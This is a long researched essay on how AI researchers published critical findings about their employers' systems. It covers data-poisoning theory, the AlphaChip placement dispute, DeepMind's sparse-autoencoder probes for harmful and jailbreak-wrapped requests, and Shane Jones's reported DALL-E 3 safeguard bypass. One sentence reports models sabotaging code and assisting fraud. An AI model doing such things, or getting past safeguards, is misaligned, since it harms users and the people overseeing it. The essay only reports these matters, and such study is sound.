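Without the company's name, readers had less information about the source. A paper calling for a halt to large models means something different when one of its authors works for a company that builds them. That author may have inside knowledge or a grievance, and readers can consider either only if they know about the job. The footnote partly made up for the missing name, but a reader who stopped at the title page would not have learned of the connection.

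The connection became known anyway. A passage in *On the Poisoning of LLMs* (Schneier, 2023) described the work as a paper El-Mhamdi had worked on "while he was at Google" and credited him with the view that filtering out attacks on training data well enough was mathematically impossible. That is a stronger claim than he and his coauthors had made. They had proved limits on averages and argued, with acknowledged gaps, that similar limits apply to large models. The blog post about Bard included "probably" before "mathematically impossible", but it also left out the step from averages to models. Both passages mentioned Google, and the company's name probably helped the argument reach people who would never have read the theorems.

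### Carlini's resignation post

Carlini works on adversarial machine learning, the study of how to attack AI systems and defend them. In 2016 he helped devise an attack that defeated defensive distillation, a method for making models harder to fool. Two years later he hid spoken commands in recordings so that Mozilla's speech recognition software detected them but human listeners did not. Researchers in this field often succeed by showing that a system is broken, which makes much of their work critical research.

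Carlini joined Google Brain in 2018, straight after his doctorate, and called it a dream job. In *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025), posted on his personal site on 5 March, he explained why he was leaving for Anthropic. Google had merged Brain into DeepMind, and he no longer believed that DeepMind's leaders supported the security and privacy research he wanted to do. He said this criticism did not apply to his colleagues or immediate managers. He wrote that he had managed to write his papers only through a willingness to "force my way through, regardless of what the rules say", though it might look to outsiders as if he had published without trouble.

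He did not explain how he forced his way through. He could have argued with reviewers until they gave in, appealed to senior managers, or submitted work before anyone had approved it. These carry very different risks for an employee, and his reference to rules suggests he at least sometimes broke them. He had sent colleagues a longer document proposing improvements to the process, but he saw no "compelling public interest" in publishing the details of his complaints. He also did not mention the paper on flaws in OpenAI's systems that other DeepMind scientists soon afterwards accused the company of blocking.

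He did publish two principles. The first is that research on security and on the flaws of machine learning should be open by default, because no organisation can solve these problems alone. The second is that scientific papers should be written for scientists, without the "puff" of a press release or the "linguistic hedging of a legal brief".

Carlini's leaked email about the lawyers' edits, written four years earlier, makes the second principle easier to understand, though he does not link the two and may have had later papers in mind. The email, which he wrote for colleagues, also gives more detail about his complaints than his public message does.

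The email also complicates the usual explanation for his departure. In *Career Update*, a short note on the post, Willison attributes the departure partly to friction over publishing after the merger with Brain. Carlini wrote that approval had become considerably harder since he joined. But the lawyers edited his paper more than two years before the 2023 merger, so DeepMind's managers may have made an existing problem worse.

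Carlini was moving to Anthropic, a competitor, which gave him a reason to present it favourably, and he was fairly open about this. He had spent more than 20 hours talking to people there, from founders to junior researchers, and believed they would treat safety research as something to share. He added that he did not completely trust the company, and that nobody should completely trust any company. His main complaint about DeepMind has some support from the company itself, which acknowledged the following month that its publication policy had changed. Only his account of how he got individual papers out rests entirely on his word.

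### What readers could see

El-Mhamdi's readers could find a footnote explaining that Google had held up the paper. Carlini's readers saw a Google researcher publishing papers, often about serious weaknesses in AI systems, and could reasonably have taken this as a sign that the company welcomed such work. If his account is right, the company did not welcome some of those papers. Totals like Dean's count of papers on responsible AI are open to the same doubt, because they may include both papers that somebody had to fight for and papers that were easily approved.

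Most staff couldn't use either man's approach. El-Mhamdi needed a second employer, and Carlini needed a reputation strong enough that managers would put up with him ignoring the rules. A junior researcher who did the same could expect less patience. Carlini also called it a privilege to be able to leave an otherwise excellent job over something he found "mildly annoying".

El-Mhamdi kept his university post. École Polytechnique's *Strengthening international research in IA with an Alliance Visiting Professorship* (2026) describes him as a professor there, working with a visiting researcher from Columbia University on large-scale AI systems. Carlini briefly considered a university job and had potential funders for a security nonprofit, but he chose Anthropic, mainly because he wanted to influence the design of the largest models before their release and thought he could do that best at a company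 that trains them. He had received assurances that he could pursue the safety work he cared about, but he did not know whether anyone else could get them.

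## The Google chip-design dispute: a rejected rebuttal, a leak and outside replication

El-Mhamdi could publish his theorems from a university because they didn't depend on anything from Google, but Satrajit Chatterjee, an engineering manager in Google's research division, wanted to publish experiments on Google's own chip designs. He and his coauthors had concluded that one of the company's most celebrated results, an AI method for laying out chips, was no better than much older software. Google refused to release their paper in March 2022 and fired him. A draft was online by the end of the month.

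### Arranging blocks on a chip

A modern chip design can contain millions of tiny components, called standard cells, and hundreds of much larger blocks, called macros, many of which are memory. The macros have to fit on a rectangle without overlapping and leave room for the cells and wires. Long wires are undesirable, and crowded ones may be impossible to route. There are too many possible arrangements to try them all, and nobody knows exactly how good one is until software has placed every cell and routed every wire.

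Programs therefore evaluate a layout using estimates. They usually estimate a wire's length as the width plus the height of the smallest rectangle around the points the wire must connect. If a wire joins points at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 4), the rectangle is 3 wide and 4 high, so the estimate is 7.

*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, Nature, 2021) describes a program trained by reinforcement learning, in which it tries layouts and improves based on their scores. The program places macros one at a time on the squares of a grid. A simpler routine then spreads out clusters of standard cells, and the program scores the layout. In the version that outsiders later tested, the score was the estimated wire length plus half a measure of density and half a measure of wire congestion. Lower scores earned higher rewards. The researchers first trained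 the program for 48 hours on 20 practice blocks, a step called pre-training, and then tuned it on each new block.

They claimed that in under six hours, not counting pre-training, the method produced layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". They also reported that it beat two established methods. Simulated annealing, from the 1980s, starts with any layout and keeps moving and swapping blocks, sometimes accepting a worse layout because it may lead to a better one. RePlAce, from the University of California San Diego, treats components as electric charges that push each other apart. Google used the new method to design its TPUs, the processors it runs AI on.

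### Doubts before publication

Chatterjee's team had to find out whether Google could sell the method. Much of what outsiders know about the team's findings comes from his *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023), a court filing that he swore was true but that gives only his side.

In 2020 Google compared its method with human experts and two commercial tools on 20 TPU blocks. In *That Chip Has Sailed*, their reply to critics, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) describe this as a blind study in which the method beat one tool by 13 blocks to 4 and the other by 15 to 1, with the rest tied. Chatterjee, apparently writing about the same study, objected that the method's 13 first places came from eight variants of it, while the commercial tools ran on default settings. He added that more than a third of one tool's runs had failed and that Google counted them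 as losses. Hiding the methods' names from the judges prevents favouritism but does not correct for a badly installed tool.

That October, his team reported that annealing "seems to reliably outperform" reinforcement learning. Managers asked for another study to reconcile the two groups. By Chatterjee's account, that study found in March 2021 that the methods did about equally well on most blocks, but that annealing was faster and did better on crowded ones. He says that Joe Jiang, an author of the Nature paper, reproduced these results. If so, at least one author knew of them three months before publication. Chatterjee also alleges that Google sent the paper to Nature without the company's usual publication review.

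### "Stronger Baselines"

In June 2021 Chatterjee and colleagues began writing "Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Placement". They argued that the Nature authors had chosen weak baselines (existing methods that a new one has to beat). The leaked draft named no authors, but the TILOS AI Institute lists them as Bae, Yazdanbakhsh, Kim, Chatterjee, Woo and Markov, some of whom worked outside Google.

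The researchers improved the annealing program by adding two kinds of move and a better starting layout, and gave both methods equal computing time. They had access to 20 TPU blocks. They pre-trained the reinforcement learning method for 48 hours on the same blocks it would be tested on, which should have given it a large advantage, and then tuned it for six more hours. It still did not beat six hours of annealing.

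They also compared the method with RePlAce on 17 public circuits from IBM, a comparison that a reviewer for Nature had asked to see. RePlAce did 26% better on the standard estimate of wire length and used about 100,000 times less computation. The draft explained that Google's program could put macros only on a coarse grid, which pushed small ones apart and stretched the wires between them. On one IBM circuit, the estimated total wire length was 44.1 units with Google's method and 27.5 with RePlAce.

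The IBM circuits date from 2004 and may differ from Google's chips, so the TPU comparison matters more to the Nature paper. Researchers outside Google can repeat the IBM comparison but not the TPU one.

### A refusal and a leak

In November 2021, the team asked for permission to publish. Jay Yagnik, a vice president who reported to Jeff Dean, set up a committee to decide. Its chairman, Jon Orwant, also reported up to Dean, who co-wrote the Nature paper. Goldie and colleagues call the committee independent, but Chatterjee complained at the time that it was not.

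On 23 March 2022 the committee told him that it would not allow publication. Orwant later gave its reasons in a court declaration, which Goldie and colleagues quote. The committee found the draft's claims "not scientifically backed by the experiments". Another Google team had reproduced the Nature results on the original data, which cast doubt on the draft's much poorer figures for reinforcement learning. The Nature authors had also given the committee short scripts that, they say, produced better results than the draft reported and beat the draft's annealing program.

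This is a serious scientific objection, because the comparison by Chatterjee's team was worthless if the team had run the method badly. But Google released neither the scripts' results nor the TPU blocks, so outsiders cannot tell who ran the method badly. Chatterjee had told the committee in February that delaying his paper for more experiments, while the Nature paper stood unchallenged, risked misleading other scientists.

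After the refusal, he said he would take the matter to Google's chief executive and the board of its parent company. Google fired him that month, according to The Star's *Fired Google AI engineer's whistleblower lawsuit moves ahead* (2023). His complaint dates the firing to 23 May, which must be an error, since he sued on 6 May. In their slides, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at UC San Diego date the draft's appearance to 28 March. Chatterjee says that he did not leak it and does not know who did. He accepts that it is authentic but calls it an older draft, so readers have been judging a version that its authors later revised.

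Amir Yazdanbakhsh, one of the Google coauthors, had taken his name off an earlier internal report on annealing at his manager's request. After the Nature paper came out, he asked to have his name put back on the report, and wrote that he feared retaliation because the manager had coauthored the Nature paper. Chatterjee alleges that Google later denied Yazdanbakhsh a promotion partly because of the time he spent on "Stronger Baselines".

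### The first outside test

In January 2022, Google released code that it said reproduced the Nature method. It supplied two important parts only as compiled programs, without source code, and left out the annealing program. For *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues wrote open replacements for the hidden parts and tested Google's code on public designs.

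Andrew Kahng and Chung-Kuan Cheng had an interest in the result because they helped create RePlAce. But Kahng had at first viewed Google's work favorably. He had reviewed the paper for Nature and written an article welcoming it in the same issue, though he remarked that the results "seem magical" and that having the code would be invaluable.

His group used three processor designs (Ariane, BlackParrot and MemPool), each in two manufacturing processes. Human designers, annealing and a commercial tool from Cadence all did better overall than Google's code. Annealing only roughly matched Google's code on timing, which is whether signals arrive soon enough for the chip to run at its intended speed.

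### Markov's two roles

Igor Markov, a specialist in chip layout, combined the San Diego results with those of "Stronger Baselines" in *The False Dawn* (Markov, 2023). A revised version appeared in Communications of the ACM as *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (Markov, 2024). He concluded that Google's method performed worse than annealing, human designers and commercial software, and that readers could have no confidence in the Nature paper's main claims.

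Goldie and colleagues point out that Markov holds a senior job at Synopsys, which sells chip-design software that competes with Google's free code. They also say he did not disclose that he had co-written "Stronger Baselines". In *The False Dawn* he had called the two studies "independent evaluations". The studies came from different teams, but he should have told readers that he was reviewing his own work and that the San Diego group had built its annealing program from the description in his draft.

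Some of his criticisms hold regardless of who employs him. Google's program minimised a score that included no calculation of timing, yet the Nature authors claimed better timing. They ran RePlAce on clusters of cells, although its makers designed it for individual cells. They also used a rough layout from commercial software to help form their own clusters, without saying so in the paper.

Markov's accusations of misconduct are much weaker. He said Google had probably tested its program on blocks too similar to those it had trained on, mainly because Google had published neither set, so nobody could compare them. He also suggested that Google might be using inferior layouts in its TPUs out of loyalty to its own method. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd, because the TPU is a multibillion-dollar project and its engineers had taken a long time to trust the layouts. They report that the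 method laid out 10, 15 and 25 blocks in three successive TPU generations. This is good evidence that the layouts work, but it doesn't show that the method is better than annealing or current commercial tools, because Google has not published what those would have achieved on the same blocks.

### Google's objections, tested

Goldie and colleagues directed their main criticism at the San Diego study, which they said had not run the method published in Nature. Kahng's group then repeated and expanded its experiments in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a journal accepted in December 2025 after two rounds of peer review. The 2023 version was an invited conference paper and had not been peer reviewed, which Google had complained about.

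Google's most important objection was that the San Diego team had skipped pre-training. Goldie and colleagues compared this to judging AlphaGo, Google's champion Go program, by a copy that had never seen a game. They were right that the team had skipped the step. But Google had written in its June 2023 instructions that the pre-trained model "cannot be shared at this time", and had reported in its documentation that training from scratch did as well as the published method or better. Goldie and colleagues reply that anyone could have pre-trained the program by running it on several examples. Outsiders still did not have the 20 TPU blocks Google had used.

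Google released a pre-trained model in August 2024. The next month, Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* named the method AlphaChip. The release let Kahng's group test the objection, and they found that pre-training matters a good deal. On a version of Ariane enlarged to 532 macros, training from scratch failed, while the pre-trained model succeeded. On BlackParrot, pre-training cut the wiring by almost a third. The table gives the results for BlackParrot in the older of the two original processes. The timing shortfall adds up how late the signals arrive, and lower is better in every column.

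| Method | Wire (metres) | Timing shortfall (nanoseconds) | Computing (CPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip from scratch | 47.8 | 1,203 | 19,068 |
| AlphaChip pre-trained | 33.2 | 1,487 | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 28.9 | 3,013 | 896 |
| RePlAce | 26.9 | 868 | 0.3 |
| Cadence's commercial tool | 23.1 | 356 | 2.6 |
| Human expert | 25.9 | 322 | Not applicable |

The computing column counts one graphics processor as ten ordinary processors and leaves out Google's pre-training. The human expert took less than 12 hours.

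Across nine combinations of design and process, annealing needed less wire than pre-trained AlphaChip in seven and reached a lower cost in six. AlphaChip had better timing than annealing in most of the nine, which is a reason for anyone who cares most about timing to prefer it. But human experts beat AlphaChip in five of the six cases involving the two larger designs, and once they and the Cadence tool are included, timing is no longer a reason to choose AlphaChip in several cases involving the larger designs.

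In 2023, the San Diego group used less computing power than the Nature authors: 26 of the parallel processes that generate practice layouts instead of 512, and eight graphics processors instead of 16. For the update, the group raised the number of processes to 256 and allowed for slower training. It kept the eight graphics processors because Google researchers had recommended that arrangement in another paper. The results on Ariane, the only design for which Google has published a result, are the best evidence that this was enough to run Google's method at least as well as Google had. Google's best cost was 0.787 (lower is better), while the San Diego group got 0.772 from scratch and 0.761 with the pre-trained model.

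Goldie and colleagues also showed from the San Diego team's own graphs that several training runs had stopped too early. Cheng and colleagues raised the number of training rounds from 200 to 400 and repeated the runs that failed. They found that the program could succeed once and fail the next time on the same machine with identical settings, which makes it hard to tell when a failure is the user's fault.

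**Unsuitable chips.** The Nature authors had worked on processes below 7 nanometres, where wiring becomes congested sooner, while the San Diego group had used 45- and 12-nanometre processes. The San Diego group added an academic 7-nanometre process and converted Google's own 7-nanometre Ariane design into a form that other tools could read. Annealing reached a cost of 0.750 on that design and, by the standard estimate, needed 14% less wire than AlphaChip.

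Cheng and colleagues go too far in listing this objection as fully answered. AlphaChip learned from TPU blocks and may do better on them, which only Google can test. Google had a similar complaint, having asked the San Diego group more than ten times for the processed circuit files behind the group's 2023 results. The group has now published its code and data, except for the 12-nanometre designs, whose results it had to rescale to protect the manufacturer's secrets.

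Goldie and colleagues called it unfair to compare their 2020 method with a closed commercial product released years later. The San Diego researchers therefore tested the 2019 version of Cadence's software on the 7-nanometre Ariane design. Its layout used 13% less wire than pre-trained AlphaChip's, but had worse timing. Google's licences for such tools barred the company from publishing such comparisons. Cadence gave the San Diego researchers permission to publish the scripts they used in their tests.

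Later tests largely supported Google in the dispute over whether AlphaChip's results depended on a rough layout borrowed from a commercial tool. In 2023, researchers at UC San Diego had found that starting from such a layout improved AlphaChip's wiring by up to 10%, a finding Markov emphasized. Goldie and colleagues responded with a test on a TPU block that showed no benefit. The San Diego group's update, which used newer code, longer training and a different version of Ariane, also found none. The Nature paper should still have mentioned the step, but it probably does not explain the paper's results.

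In its update, San Diego checked whether layouts that scored lower on the cost formula also made better chips. On a scale where 1 means two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated, the cost scored 0.40 against final wire length, 0.32 against power and under 0.10 against both measures of timing. Google had called the weak correlations in the 2023 study normal for machine learning, and had complained that they came from a single chip and only from its better layouts. That complaint still applies, because the update also used a single chip and only low-cost layouts. Even so, these weak correlations are a reason to give the finished chips more weight than the cost scores, including those that favour annealing.

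The two sides also disagree about what Google's engineers told the San Diego researchers. Markov writes that the engineers reviewed the 2023 paper carefully and raised no objections. Goldie and colleagues write that the engineers had confirmed only one introductory example and had warned about computing power before publication. Neither side has published the full correspondence, which would settle this.

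### Nature's investigation

In September 2023 Nature attached a note to the paper warning readers that its performance claims were in question and that the editors were investigating. Kahng retracted his article welcoming the paper. The investigation ended in April 2024, when Karl Ziemelis, a senior editor at the journal, wrote to the authors that "there is little that actually needs correcting". In September 2024 Nature removed its note and published an addendum in which the authors described the method further and reported on its use.

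Goldie and colleagues are the source for Ziemelis's message, and they treat the outcome as complete vindication. The outcome does count against Markov's charge of misconduct, because the journal's editors had seen the accusations and did not retract the paper. But they were deciding whether the paper needed correcting, and San Diego's tests of the pre-trained model came later. Markov replied that the addendum had addressed none of the major concerns. He also told Communications of the ACM that the released model was "not better than annealing".

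Google says a second team inside the company reproduced the Nature results before the company released the code. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction from outside Google. Other researchers have repeated the San Diego team's annealing results. Reinforcement learning may yet catch up, but the title of *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) implies that it hasn't yet reached expert level.

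### A lawsuit about fraud

Chatterjee is suing under a California law that protects employees who report conduct they reasonably believe is illegal. A complaint that Google chose weak baselines would not qualify on its own, so he has to present the disagreement as suspected fraud. He argues that Google's claims could have misled its shareholders and "Company S", a maker of chip-design software that was discussing a cloud-computing deal worth about $120 million.

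In a September 2020 email that is one of his main exhibits, Goldie suggested telling Company S only that Google did not wish to turn the method into a product, because the firm would then assume that the method didn't compare "*that* favorably". This is evasive, but it would have lowered Company S's opinion of the method, so the email is weak evidence of an attempt to inflate it.

Google says Chatterjee made baseless accusations against colleagues. Goldie and colleagues quote a company investigator's sworn statement that Chatterjee had admitted having no evidence of fraud. He denies saying so. The Star reported that in July 2023 Judge Frederick Chung tentatively refused to dismiss the case. The judge found that Chatterjee had adequately supported his claim of retaliation, but did not decide whether fraud had occurred. News coverage of the case seems to end with that ruling.

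Even a verdict would not settle whether annealing is better than AlphaChip, because Chatterjee could win by showing that he had reasonable grounds for suspicion. He also states in his complaint that he is not treating the refusal to publish "Stronger Baselines" as a legal wrong, so the court does not need to rule on it.

The journal accepted San Diego's full test more than three and a half years after that refusal, and Google's delay in releasing the pre-trained model accounts for over two of those years. In the meantime, engineers deciding whether to adopt the method had to choose between a Nature paper and an unsigned draft whose best-known author was in court with Google. The San Diego researchers have since confirmed the draft's broad conclusion about annealing on public designs. Outsiders still can't check the draft's results on the 20 TPU blocks or the Nature paper's results on its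 own blocks, because Google has released neither set.

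## Current staff who post findings online: DeepMind's forum reports and a Microsoft engineer's letter

Satrajit Chatterjee lost his job at Google, and his team's draft was leaked. Other researchers post critical findings under their own names and keep working for their companies. In March 2025, eight Google DeepMind researchers announced on the Alignment Forum that a method they had invested heavily in had performed worse than a much simpler one. Google accepted that post. In December 2023, Microsoft engineer Shane Jones published a letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI to withdraw an image generator. Jones says Microsoft's lawyers demanded that he delete it.

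### A dictionary for a model's activity

When a language model reads text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A single number rarely represents anything a person could name. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the list as a combination of patterns from a large dictionary. It learns these patterns without human labels, and researchers hope each will match a recognisable concept.

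Suppose a model produced only three numbers, and the dictionary held the pattern (1, 0, 1) for questions and (0, 1, 0) for cooking. If the model produced (2, 3, 2), which is twice the first pattern plus three times the second, a researcher could tell that the text was a question about cooking. The DeepMind team trained some real dictionaries with about 131,000 patterns, only a few of which apply to any one word.

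Training minimizes the sum of the squared difference between the original list and the version rebuilt from the dictionary, and a penalty for every pattern in use. A low total means that a few patterns capture most of the list. Those patterns still may not be the concepts the model uses, and nobody has a catalog of those concepts to compare them with.

In the DeepMind report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore looked for a practical test. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders would ever help with something as hard as catching a deceptive model, they should already be useful for an easier task.

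### Losing to a linear probe

The team chose the task of recognising harmful requests to Gemma 2, a Google model with nine billion parameters, from the model's activations alone. The standard tool for this is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results. A high total marks the request as harmful. The team compared this tool with probes that could use only a few of the autoencoder's patterns.

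The researchers expected the restricted probes to do better on unfamiliar requests, because a probe that relies on a few meaningful concepts should have less opportunity to pick up accidental features of its training examples than one that uses thousands of numbers. They trained both kinds on 4,046 requests and tested them on 3,850 from different sources. Some of the harmful requests were wrapped in text meant to get past a model's safety training. Some harmless ones looked alarming, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The final test used wrappers and types of alarming but harmless requests that had not appeared in training.

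The team scored each probe by how often it would rank a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe would score 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on its training examples, 1.0 on similar new ones and 0.999 on the unfamiliar set. A probe using a single pattern could not fit the training examples. A probe using about 20 patterns fit them and did well on similar requests, but it did worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar ones, where the team had expected it to do better. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

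The researchers also trained a linear probe on the original autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations, instead of on the activations themselves. The probe's score dropped by less than 0.002 on similar requests but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Part of the problem was that the autoencoder discarded information that mattered most when the requests changed.

The autoencoders did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the team's data. One of the patterns that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. All the questions in the data were harmless, and every harmful request was an instruction, so a probe could have scored well by looking for punctuation. The team removed such clues before the main comparison, which also helped the linear probe, and acknowledged that this tilted the result somewhat against autoencoders.

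Smith and colleagues called the outcome disheartening but said it would not have changed their plans by itself. Other groups had also reported poor results with sparse autoencoders, for example when using them to remove knowledge from a model. Given the combined evidence, Smith's team decided to cut back its basic research on the method and keep it as one tool among others. The team also speculated that the field had invested too much in it.

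That finding was awkward for a team to publish about its own specialty, especially since DeepMind had released Gemma Scope, a large set of autoencoders, for other researchers to use. But the report did Google little commercial harm, because the company does not sell sparse autoencoders and the strong result for linear probes pointed to a way of monitoring its models for misuse that takes little compute.

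### Publishing first, judging afterwards

The team posted the work because they "didn't consider [it] a good fit for turning into a paper". The report is a collection of short pieces on loosely related experiments, and one still contains a bracketed reminder to add a cross-reference. Conference reviewers would probably have wanted a single argument and taken months to reach a decision.

The Alignment Forum, which opened in 2018, suits unfinished work of this kind. The team behind LessWrong runs it, and everything on it also appears on LessWrong. The AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021) invites anything a researcher might bring up with a colleague in the lab. At that time, 50 to 100 members could post without review and promote other people's LessWrong posts to the forum. Anyone else's submission appeared on LessWrong while it waited up to three days for a decision from the forum.

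Working at a leading laboratory does not guarantee membership of the Alignment Forum. *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership* complains about how the forum handles applications, and a moderator replied that the team "basically never" invites people without a long record of good contributions. Another moderator explained in *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum?* that members' votes also count towards a separate forum score. The forum therefore checks authors more than texts. An established member can publish at once, and readers judge the work afterwards through votes and comments, which the FAQ calls "peer review" (the quotation marks are the FAQ's).

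### Comments as review

Some comments on the DeepMind report resembled good conference reviews. Sam Marks, who studies the internals of language models at Anthropic, argued that the experiment provided little evidence about sparse autoencoders in particular. He wrote that even a perfect dictionary might not help a probe that uses only a few of its entries. In his view, the team had tested whether classifiers work better on unfamiliar data when they depend on a few sensible concepts. He thought a fairer test would let a person read the patterns and decide which ones the probe should ignore.

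One of the DeepMind authors replied that the team had changed its plan because of many failures, of which this was the most memorable, and that its members disagreed about how much weight to give it. He still thought the size of the gap was a bad sign. If a simple probe can detect harmful intent and the dictionary cannot, then either harmful intent is not a real concept in the model or the dictionary missed it. Marks later conceded that researchers who had hoped for a complete and accurate account of how a model works probably did have to lower their expectations.

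The team had changed the training penalty to discourage patterns that apply very often. Another reader objected that such patterns might be real features of the model, and that breaking them up could produce a dictionary that looked clearer but was less accurate. An author agreed that this was plausible. He said the team would probably have checked it further if they had been continuing the work, but he thought it was better to release the idea than not. A conference reviewer might have asked for that check before publication.

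A moderator picked the post for LessWrong's curated list, partly because it reported negative results. Votes like these reward candour, which conferences often do not, but they measure what readers think of a post. The commenters mostly argued about what the results meant, and none reported rerunning the experiment.

Two of the DeepMind authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also co-authored a conventional paper on the subject. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that the autoencoders occasionally performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods brought no consistent improvement. Simpler methods could also find accidental clues in a dataset, so even the question-mark discovery may not have needed an autoencoder. The paper passed peer review at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML),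 so Google's staff could also publish negative results formally and were not using the forum to get around a refusal.

The paper had grown out of a more hopeful forum post. A few months after that post, the paper's two lead authors wrote in another, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, that the results were "now substantially more negative." People who had read only the first post would have come away too optimistic, but the authors published the correction where those people were likely to see it.

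### Sparse autoencoders in 2026

Later work has supported the team's doubts. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the method on artificial data, the only kind for which the true features are known in advance. In the paper's conference version, three of four leading designs found only 7–9% of those features, although the rebuilt data matched about 71% of the variation in the original. A dictionary can therefore rebuild the data fairly well from mostly wrong entries, though artificial data may be unlike a real model's activations.

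Peng, Movva and colleagues still defend the method in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. They accept that it may be a poor way to act on concepts researchers can already name, but argue that it is especially good at finding concepts nobody had thought to look for. DeepMind's experience fits this well, since the autoencoder did badly at detecting harmful intent, which the team had specified, but usefully exposed the question marks, which the team had not noticed.

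DeepMind's team has moved further away from trying to understand models completely. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described a preference for problems where researchers can measure success using today's models. He cited work at Anthropic in which simply adjusting a model's activations was more effective than complex methods.

### Research blogs and permission to post

Other companies have set up their own sites for informal research. Anthropic's safety researchers use the *Alignment Science Blog* for early findings that they "don't think warrant a full publication", and also for summaries of full papers. OpenAI opened a similar blog in December 2025. OpenAI's *Hello World* compares it to a lab notebook and says it will include work "that otherwise wouldn't have been published".

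In *Announcing: OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog*, Bashkansky (2025) explained why staff wanted the blog. When she joined OpenAI's alignment team that January, she found more safety research than she had expected, much of it too short or informal for the company's main blog. Most of her colleagues did not use LessWrong. Some of OpenAI's research therefore went unpublished because staff had no suitable place to post it, which outsiders could easily have mistaken for suppression.

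These blogs do carry unflattering results. In August 2025 Anthropic published its assessment of OpenAI's models, as part of an exercise in which each company tested the other's models. DeepMind scientists say their managers blocked similar work for fear of seeming hostile, but in this case both companies had agreed to it. In July 2026 Anthropic's blog described models from several developers sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Anthropic presents itself as unusually worried about such behavior, so evidence of it may harm the company less than it would harm a rival. Anthropic also runs the site, so it can decline a post without anyone outside knowing.

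DeepMind staff discussed the same choice in the comments on Bashkansky's announcement. One commenter suggested that DeepMind might copy the idea, subject to researchers' time and "Google's internal publication restrictions". A member of DeepMind's safety staff replied that they mostly posted informal work to LessWrong and the Alignment Forum without going through a company blog. He thought a separate website would do little for readers and would mainly attach the company's brand to the research. Neither commenter said whether someone at Google has to approve a forum post first.

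DeepMind's staff post often. The forum profile of Rohin Shah, a coauthor of the autoencoder report, lists four more posts between April and November 2025, several of which link to papers or the company's blog. Lewis Smith opened a more personal essay by warning that the views were his own, not his team's. Carlini likewise used his own website to criticise DeepMind's leaders.

On the forum in March 2025, DeepMind appeared to be a laboratory that published its own failures. Within about a week, as The Next Web noted at the time, the Financial Times was reporting that DeepMind had made papers harder to publish. Both can be true, because current staff usually post under their own names only what their employer approves of or doesn't mind. Their posts are therefore good evidence of what the company tolerates but weak evidence of what it refuses. The comparisons in which Gemini reportedly did badly,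 for example, would not have appeared on the forum alongside the autoencoder report.

### Shane Jones's deleted letter

Jones's case is unusual because his employer's objection to his post became public. He was a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, whose image tools relied on OpenAI's DALL-E 3. In late 2023, he came to believe he had found a way around DALL-E 3's safeguards that would let people create violent and sexual images.

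In GeekWire's *Microsoft AI engineer says company thwarted attempt to expose DALL-E 3*, the fullest account, Jones says he told his managers about the problem on 1 December and, on their instructions, filed a report with Microsoft's security incident system. Microsoft replied the same day that the problem did not seem to affect its network or accounts, referred him to OpenAI's website, and closed the case. He wrote to OpenAI on 9 December and got no reply. On 14 December he posted an open letter on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, asking OpenAI's board to take DALL-E 3 off the market.

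Jones told his managers about the post. One of them soon told him that the legal department wanted it removed immediately and would explain why later. He deleted it, then asked for the explanation repeatedly over the next month without getting one.

Jones gave OpenAI only five days to deal with his report before he went public. Microsoft could reasonably have objected to this, but by his account nobody there raised it with him. He had also already tried Microsoft's own reporting system and been turned away.

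On 30 January 2024, days after fake explicit images of Taylor Swift spread online, the Microsoft engineer wrote to Washington state's attorney general, both of its US senators and a member of Congress. He attached the letter he had deleted from LinkedIn at Microsoft's demand, and GeekWire published the whole text. The demand ended up drawing more attention to the letter, which might otherwise have gone no further than LinkedIn.

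Both companies then rejected his central claim. Microsoft said it had investigated and found that his techniques "did not bypass our safety filters" in any of its image products. It also said it had recommended its internal channels so that it could test his concerns before he went public, and that a senior product leader had passed his report to OpenAI. OpenAI said it had looked into the report immediately and that the technique did not get past its safety systems. Jones responded by producing the message that had closed his case, which shows that he had used the channel Microsoft recommended. The message is not evidence that the flaw was real, and outsiders could not determine whether it was because neither company released test results with its statement.

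His next complaint was easier to check. On 6 March 2024 he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and to Microsoft's board about Copilot Designer, the company's image tool. He had previously described a way around safeguards, but now he said that ordinary, harmless requests sometimes produced sexualised images of women, and that other pictures included violence or underage drinking. He told O'Brien (2024), in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*, that ChatGPT used the same underlying model but did not produce the same results, because OpenAI had added its own safeguards. If so, Microsoft could have fixed much of the problem without waiting for OpenAI.

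The companies' January denials do not address this, since a tool can produce harmful images from innocent requests even if nobody has bypassed its filters. *Shane Jones*, a case study by the AI whistleblower support organisation AIWI, notes that CNBC reproduced some of the images Jones described.

Jones had repeatedly asked Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards. According to Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter*, he told the FTC that Microsoft had refused and that he now wanted the company to add warnings to the product. He was particularly concerned that Microsoft was marketing it to children. He added, in a passage quoted in WHDH's *A Microsoft employee warns*, that he still did not know whether Microsoft had delivered his December letter to OpenAI's board.

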